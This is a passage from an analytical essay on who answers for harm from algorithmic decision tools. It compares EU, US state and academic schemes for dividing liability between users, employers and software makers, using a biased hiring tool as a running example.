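The findings against Robodebt's senior officials most closely match the philosophers' two conditions for blame. These officials had the power to stop the scheme, and they had received warnings or could easily have asked for advice. The clerks who processed the notices were not the main people blamed. The case may be unusual, though, because the scheme was unlawful from the start. Investigators could establish that with a legal opinion, without showing that a model treated one group worse than another.

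The match between defendant and decision-maker is much poorer in Woodruff's case. Oliver was the only defendant left by the end, but the analyst made the decision that depended most on the software when he chose one face out of 73. Levy found nothing in the record to show how he chose it. The analyst was probably better placed than Oliver to know how unreliable the search was, since he had the blurred picture and the list of other candidates. He was not a defendant in the final case, perhaps because wrongful-arrest law focuses on whoever obtains the warrant.

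The mismatch between authority and liability is clearest for judges, and it is deliberate. A Wisconsin judge has full authority over the sentence and receives a written warning about the risk score, but can't be held liable for ignoring the warning. Doctors are liable for departing from what other doctors do, so their liability depends only loosely on what they know. A doctor who suspected that the kidney formula was unfair but used it anyway was safer from liability than one who ignored it and turned out to be wrong.

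Rank also affected what people lost. Rutte's government resigned because ministers must answer for their departments, whether or not they are personally to blame, and he was back in power within a year. A detective or doctor has no such office to resign from and may find it harder to recover from public criticism.

Accountability depended largely on whether someone could prove what the user had known. The Royal Commission had thousands of internal documents. Osorio has the warrant request, which shows what the detective did not tell the magistrate. Without such records, a user who asks no questions is often less likely to be held to account than one who asks and ignores the answer. The Australian code reduced that advantage by treating a failure to seek advice as misconduct in itself. Levy could not do the same in Oliver's case, because the law she had to apply did not require a detective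 with probable cause to make the 15-minute drive.

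## Schemes for dividing accountability between user, organisation and maker

Most of those cases depended on laws much older than the software. Legislators and scholars have since worked out ways to divide the duties between user, deployer and maker in advance, and some are now law. The hiring example is a useful test of these schemes. The tool marked people down for career breaks and recommended group B half as often as group A, and the recruiter, who had one working day to review 400 applications, accepted every recommendation.

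### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, which include CV-sorting software for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Most of the duties fall on the maker. It must examine its training data for bias, document how accurate the tool is for particular groups, and make the tool log its operation. Under Article 14, it must also design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and "remain aware" of automation bias.

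Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that the maker decides which oversight measures a tool needs, the deployer puts them into practice, and the deployer's staff do the overseeing. They call these staff the "last and weakest link". They object that the maker chooses the measures without knowing the conditions in which people will use the tool, and that the deployer, which does know them, has little say in the choice. The Act makes the maker collect information once the tool is in use, but it doesn't oblige the maker and deployer to cooperate beforehand.

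In the hiring example, the maker could be in breach if it never checked what the model had learned about career breaks. The employer could be in breach for not supporting the recruiter adequately, since it gave her only 72 seconds per application. The recruiter has no duties of her own under either article. A regulator would have to prove that a company had neglected a duty, but not that the tool had discriminated against anyone. It could then fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies).

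The rejected applicant gets none of that money. She can complain to the regulator and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in its decision, but to get compensation she has to sue under national equality law. Once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. The employer can try to justify the tool's criteria, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* (1990), a sex discrimination case, that lack of fault is not a defence.

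### A split that does not match the causes of over-reliance

The AI Act mentions automation bias in Article 14, among the maker's duties, but not in Article 26, which covers the deployer's. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the reasons people rely too much on a tool. The maker controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and having to answer for the results also matter, and these depend largely on the deployer. Even a perfect warning on every screen of the hiring tool would not give the recruiter more than 72 seconds.

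Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, because the training it requires should cover a risk that Article 14 expressly names. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it because the duties do not apply yet. Even if courts accepted it, a company might only have to make its staff aware of automation bias, and makers may decide that a short notice is enough. A notice alone would probably do little for the people in group B, since professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory program despite a warning.

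For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier place more emphasis on the word "effectively" in Article 14 and argue that makers should have to take measures that reduce over-reliance in practice. They also see a risk that a maker could protect itself by designing a tool that encourages users to doubt its output, which would harm the employer and the applicants when users mistakenly override it.

Proving a breach would be hard because awareness is a state of mind, and one can rarely tell from a single decision that automation bias caused it. The most practical evidence, in their view, is an expert's review of people's working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions. The recruiter's log would be unusually clear evidence, since it would show 400 decisions in eight hours.

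The two companies may also disagree about what counts as a fair result. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a maker that promises to keep every group's selection rate at 80% or more of the highest group's rate. The employer's overseer then finds that the tool has selected three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The tool has missed the maker's target, but one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer might reasonably see no problem. A ratio of 50% among 400 applicants would be much harder to dismiss. The maker's target also doesn't bind the overseer, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

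Makers can avoid the high-risk duties by judging for themselves that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn such support into the real decision. This exception shouldn't help the maker of the hiring tool, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Data protection law applies separately from the Act. After the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, a recommendation that the employer follows closely may count as an automated decision, even if a trained person approved it.

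### The delay to December 2027

The duties for recruitment tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to December 2, 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

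Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. That time could be useful, because Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and it is easier to add such a clause to an unfinished standard than to amend the Act again. Until the duties apply, European applicants must rely on equality and data protection law.

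### Why EU liability law does little for a rejected applicant

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker must pay for damage from a defective product even if the maker was not careless, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court may presume one.

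This would help a patient whose diagnostic software failed, but it does little for a rejected applicant because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Her main loss, the wages she would have earned, is purely economic, and under the directive's preamble neither purely economic loss nor discrimination is enough by itself to make a maker liable. She might have a claim if the rejection made her clinically depressed, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the tool.

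A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case it would make easier. She would still have had to prove fault, but a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presumed fault if the company refused. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

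The EU has therefore set detailed duties for makers without giving people like the applicant an easy way to claim damages from them. Some US states have tried to deal with compensation more directly.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

In 2024 Colorado passed a law, similar to the EU's, that required both makers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to carry out annual impact assessments and run risk management programmes. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, these measures could protect them from enforcement by the state's attorney general.

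The duty of care never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement that dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and the special defences (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

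The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, relies mainly on disclosure. The maker must tell the deployer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are and how people should review its output. An employer that deploys the tool must tell applicants that it does so and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe in plain language what part the tool played.

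The applicant can then correct false information about herself, but not the score or prediction. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines more precisely than any of the policies Green examined. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained in the task, know the main factors behind the tool's output, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the output.

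The recruiter's work would clearly fall short of this definition, but the definition applies to a reconsideration requested by a rejected person, not to the original decision. The employer must offer a review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". If all 310 rejected applicants asked for one, and each took six minutes, the reviewers would need 31 hours, roughly the time the employer saved by not having anyone read the applications properly. The employer might still argue that this is too much.

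The law's liability rules are more original. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court must divide fault between makers and deployers according to how much each contributed. A maker is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the maker intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. The deployer remains liable for its own acts. Applicants may therefore be able to hold a maker liable without the agency theory from the Workday case, though no court has yet interpreted the provision.

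Suppose the court awards the applicants $2 million. It finds the maker 60% at fault, because the maker knew that the model penalised career breaks and didn't disclose this, and the employer 40% at fault, because it never compared the two groups. The maker would owe $1.2 million and the employer $800,000. The applicants would first have to prove that the tool's use broke Colorado's discrimination law, and the new statute doesn't make that easier.

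Goodwin expects the rules to encourage makers to define a tool's intended uses carefully in their contracts. A maker might write that the employer must read every application, then argue that the recruiter misused the tool. That argument should fail if the maker also advertised the tool as a way to reject applicants automatically, because advertised uses also count as intended uses.

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to give notice and keep records. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff, but until 2030 a company usually has 60 days to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. The state set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time post, so the attorney general is unlikely to act soon against most companies that ignore the law.

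### Illinois and California

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for such a group, and they must give notice that they use AI. An applicant can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights, and later sue, without having to prove intent.

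In the hiring example, she would rely on the selection rates of 30% and 15%, and the employer would have to pay. The text does not define when an employer can justify such a gap, so the courts will have to decide how far the usual defence of business necessity applies. It also places no duty on the maker. The law gives employers a strong reason to ask for test results before they buy a tool, but a small employer may not get them.

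California puts more emphasis on evidence. It finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. One set, in force since October 2025, applies the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated tools and requires employers to keep the tools' data for four years. A company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent, which supports the claims against Workday. The regulations also make bias testing relevant to both claims and defences, including the quality and recency of the tests and the company's response to the results. An employer that had found the gap and switched to the fairer version would therefore be in a much stronger legal position than one that had found it and done nothing.

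The other set of rules comes from the state's privacy agency and covers larger businesses. From January 2027, they must give people notice and, on request, an explanation when a tool replaces human judgement in important decisions such as hiring. Human involvement exempts a business from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves everything without reading it does not meet that test, so her employer would still have to follow the rules.

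California's newest law, SB 947, would not help the applicant because it does not cover hiring. The No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026), also from McNerney's office, explains that a person must review and corroborate the decision if the system was the main evaluator. Officials enforce the law, and workers cannot sue under it.

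SB 947 became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The bill's August text set a starting date of July 1, 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. According to Ogletree Deakins, that version would have required employers to notify job applicants as well as employees, and Newsom objected to its "overly broad restrictions".

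A manager must do more to meet a duty to corroborate than a duty to be present. Suppose a tool recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity. A manager who only clicks "approve" has not corroborated the recommendation, whereas one who checks the shift records may find that the worker was on medical leave. Even a manager who checks the records could miss a pattern across hundreds of dismissals, for the same reason that the recruiter does.

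### Texas's intent standard

Texas has the narrowest rule. Since January 2026, its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. The attorney general enforces the law, and victims can't sue under it.

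The rule would cover an employer that programmed a tool to reject older people, as the EEOC accused iTutorGroup of doing. In the hiring example, nobody at either company wanted to exclude group B, so neither company would have to pay. That might change if an executive had learned that career breaks caused the gap and kept the feature because of it. The applicant's lawyers would need emails or witnesses to prove this, and the employer has little reason to look for them.

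Supporters can fairly say that companies know what this rule prohibits, and that the state penalises only clear wrongdoing, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation the company can't correct. The law is therefore a reasonable standard for blame, but a very weak way to deal with bias that software learns from old records. Federal agencies have also largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, so a Texan applicant depends mainly on private lawsuits under other laws.

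### Approval before adoption

Green, who argued that human oversight often legitimises bad tools, proposes that government agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is. It would then ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the tool is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the tool is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the software.

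An agency that wants people and software to decide together would have to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing the tool first on ordinary volunteers, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use it. The agency would publish its findings and its plans for monitoring the tool, and members of the public would help decide whether to approve it.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example is a city government. A trial on old applications shows that the tool recommends group B half as often as group A, and that recruiters who use it don't close the gap. The city would learn, before rejecting anybody, that it had to find a better version or do without the tool. The officials who signed the report would have to answer for it, and the recruiter would be much less likely to become the scapegoat.

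This is the only scheme here designed mainly to keep biased tools out of use. It puts the burden of proof on the organisation with the best access to the evidence. But it offers nothing to people later treated unfairly because of an approved tool, and many agencies lack the staff to run good experiments. Public approval may also become a formality. In *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, Bunnell argues that transparency and oversight measures, including a 2018 New York City law that ordered a review of the city's systems, have largely failed to change how governments use algorithms. He proposes an independent state or local commission that could make rules, hear cases and enforce its decisions.

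Green's proposal covers only the public sector. A private employer has no comparable public to consult, although a law could require it to test a tool on its own recruiters and publish the results.

### Safe harbours for deployers who audit

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it has taken specified precautions. Texas has one for companies that discover their own violation through testing and otherwise follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Colorado's 2024 law also had one. Safe harbours appeal to people who worry that companies avoid testing because a bad result could become evidence against them.

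How well this works depends on what counts as an audit. In the hiring example, a test on only 20 old applications from each group has about a one-in-six chance of missing the bias. An employer who could commission three such tests and show the court only the best would have roughly a 40% chance of getting a clean result for a badly biased tool. A sensible law would require employers to test enough applications (at least 120 from each group for a gap this size), disclose every test, and act on the results.

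New York City's experience suggests that many employers won't publish bias audits voluntarily. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to have some hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark and gives no immunity. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool is influential enough to need an audit. A safe harbour would give employers a better reason to publish, as long as the law made it clear which tools need an audit.

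The main objection to full immunity is that if a properly audited tool still discriminates, for instance against people with a disability too rare for the audit to detect, the applicants it harms bear the loss. A better compromise would be to protect careful employers from fines and punitive damages but still make them pay lost wages and fix the tool. New Jersey and California offer less protection, since they treat testing as evidence but don't guarantee that it will reduce an employer's liability.

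An employer that wants the protection should also have to show its tests to the other side. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege kept the company's bias tests from the applicants. It would be unfair to let a company use favourable test results as a defence and keep unfavourable ones secret.

### Treating the tool like an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must generally pay for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, make a related argument about AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but a program has no intentions, so a company could escape those rules by replacing its staff with software. Ayres and Balkin want the law to judge AI by objective standards of behaviour and to hold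 the people and companies behind it responsible, so that a company does not owe less care when it uses a program to do a person's job.

Their detailed examples are defamation and copyright, but the argument also applies to hiring. If an assistant secretly threw out every application from group B, the employer would have to answer for it. If a program did the same, a court could treat the program's action as if an assistant had done it intentionally. The applicant would need to prove what the tool did, but not that any manager knew or was careless. This would fill the gap that Texas leaves, at least for tools that use a protected trait directly.

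Career breaks are a harder case, because a human assistant might mark applicants down for them in the sincere belief that they predict poor performance, and most courts wouldn't call that intentional discrimination. Comparing the tool with him would leave the applicant with the same problem, so to win she would have to claim disparate impact instead.

The comparison also doesn't settle who the tool's employer is. The most obvious employer is the company using it to fill the vacancy, but the maker trained it, can change it overnight and may supply 500 employers at once. In the Workday case, Judge Lin instead treated the software company as a possible agent of the employers, so both could be liable. That fits how these tools work better than treating each customer as if it had hired an independent assistant.

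Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongful harm its tool causes even if it audited the tool carefully, so the audit earns it no protection. But that liability also gives the employer a reason to keep looking for bias after it has met the minimum standard for a safe harbour.

### Joint liability and indemnity clauses

Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole sum from any liable company, which can try to recover a share from the others. European data protection law already works this way. If a maker and a deployer are both responsible for the damage from the same unlawful use of personal data, the victim can claim full compensation from either.

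The difference matters when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose the maker in the Colorado example goes bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the applicants get the employer's $800,000 and may lose the other $1.2 million. Under joint liability, the employer pays the full $2 million and has to claim the maker's share from the bankrupt company. Joint liability also lets the applicants collect before the companies settle who knew what, which helps them because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

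Colorado's new law does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so the applicants' position depends on older rules. Goodwin says the law rules out such liability, which is slightly stronger than the text.

Joint liability can be harsh on a company that did little wrong. A small employer that was 10% at fault could have to pay all the damages because its supplier has collapsed. In injury cases, many US states limit joint liability to defendants above a set share of the fault, often 50%. The same limit in hiring cases would protect small employers, but applicants would receive less compensation when a supplier couldn't pay.

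A law that divides liability achieves little if the stronger company can shift its share back by contract. Colorado law voids any clause that makes one party cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination, so the maker in the example could not make the employer reimburse its $1.2 million. The law makes an exception if the employer used the tool for something the maker had never intended and the maker had made the required disclosures. Both companies can still buy insurance.

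The ban also works against some employers, because a maker can no longer promise to cover a worried customer's share of the fault. A maker that expects to pay more will probably also charge more. These drawbacks are acceptable if makers test their tools as a result, but a small employer may notice only the higher price.

### Logs that record what the user saw

All of these schemes work better with good records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation, which makes them easier to trace and monitor, according to Corrêa and colleagues. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, and these may include the tool's version and change history. That would help an expert reconstruct the model, but it might not show what was on the recruiter's screen.

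A more useful log would record the recommendation, any reasons the tool displayed, which documents the recruiter opened and for how long, and her decision. It should also include her deadline and what happened when she or her colleagues overruled the tool. Without that context, the log could make her look careless. If it showed only that she had opened 12 of the 310 rejected applications, her employer could say that she had every opportunity to read the rest, even though her deadline left her too little time.

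Employers need to keep the records at least until the deadline for filing a complaint has passed. US applicants have up to 300 days in many states to file a federal complaint, so the AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short there. California's four-year period is safer. If an employer had lost its logs, a court could also presume that they would have counted against it, much as the EU's abandoned directive would have presumed fault when a company refused to hand over evidence.

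Detailed logs are also a form of surveillance. A recruiter who knows that her employer is timing her may leave each application open for three minutes while she does something else. Employers could use the same data to push staff to work faster. A law should therefore restrict the use of logs to investigating decisions, and entitle the recruiter to a copy if anyone uses them against her.

### How the schemes compare

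The table applies each scheme to the hiring example. None of them makes the recruiter pay.

| Scheme | Who pays or answers | Proof needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Maker or employer, through fines | Breach of a duty on design, oversight or records | No compensation for the applicant |
| EU equality law | Employer | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then rebut | The applicant rarely has the figures |
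| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Maker | A defect that caused injury or damage to property or data | Lost wages alone don't count |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Maker and employer, each for its share of the fault | Discrimination under existing state law, then each company's fault | Disputes over the tool's intended use |
| Illinois | Employer | A discriminatory effect | No duty on the maker |
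| California | Employer, and a maker that acts as its agent | Discrimination under state law, with bias tests as evidence | SB 947's duty to corroborate does not cover hiring |
| Texas | Maker or employer, through penalties to the state | Intent to discriminate | Misses most bias that software learns |
| Approval before adoption | Officials who approved the tool | The agency must show that the tool and its oversight work | Public sector only, and no compensation |
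| Safe harbour | Employer, unless it audited properly | The employer must show an adequate audit | Weak audits, and victims of bias that a good audit missed |
| Vicarious liability | Employer, and perhaps the maker | The tool did something that would be unlawful if an employee did it | Hard to apply to proxies such as career breaks |
| Joint liability | Either company in full, with a claim against the other | Discrimination for which both are responsible | A company with little fault may pay for everything |
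| Limits on indemnity clauses | Each company for its own fault | The clause shifts the cost of a company's own acts | Higher prices for small employers |
| Logs of what the user saw | Nobody directly, but they help to show who was at fault | The employer must produce the records | Surveillance of the user |
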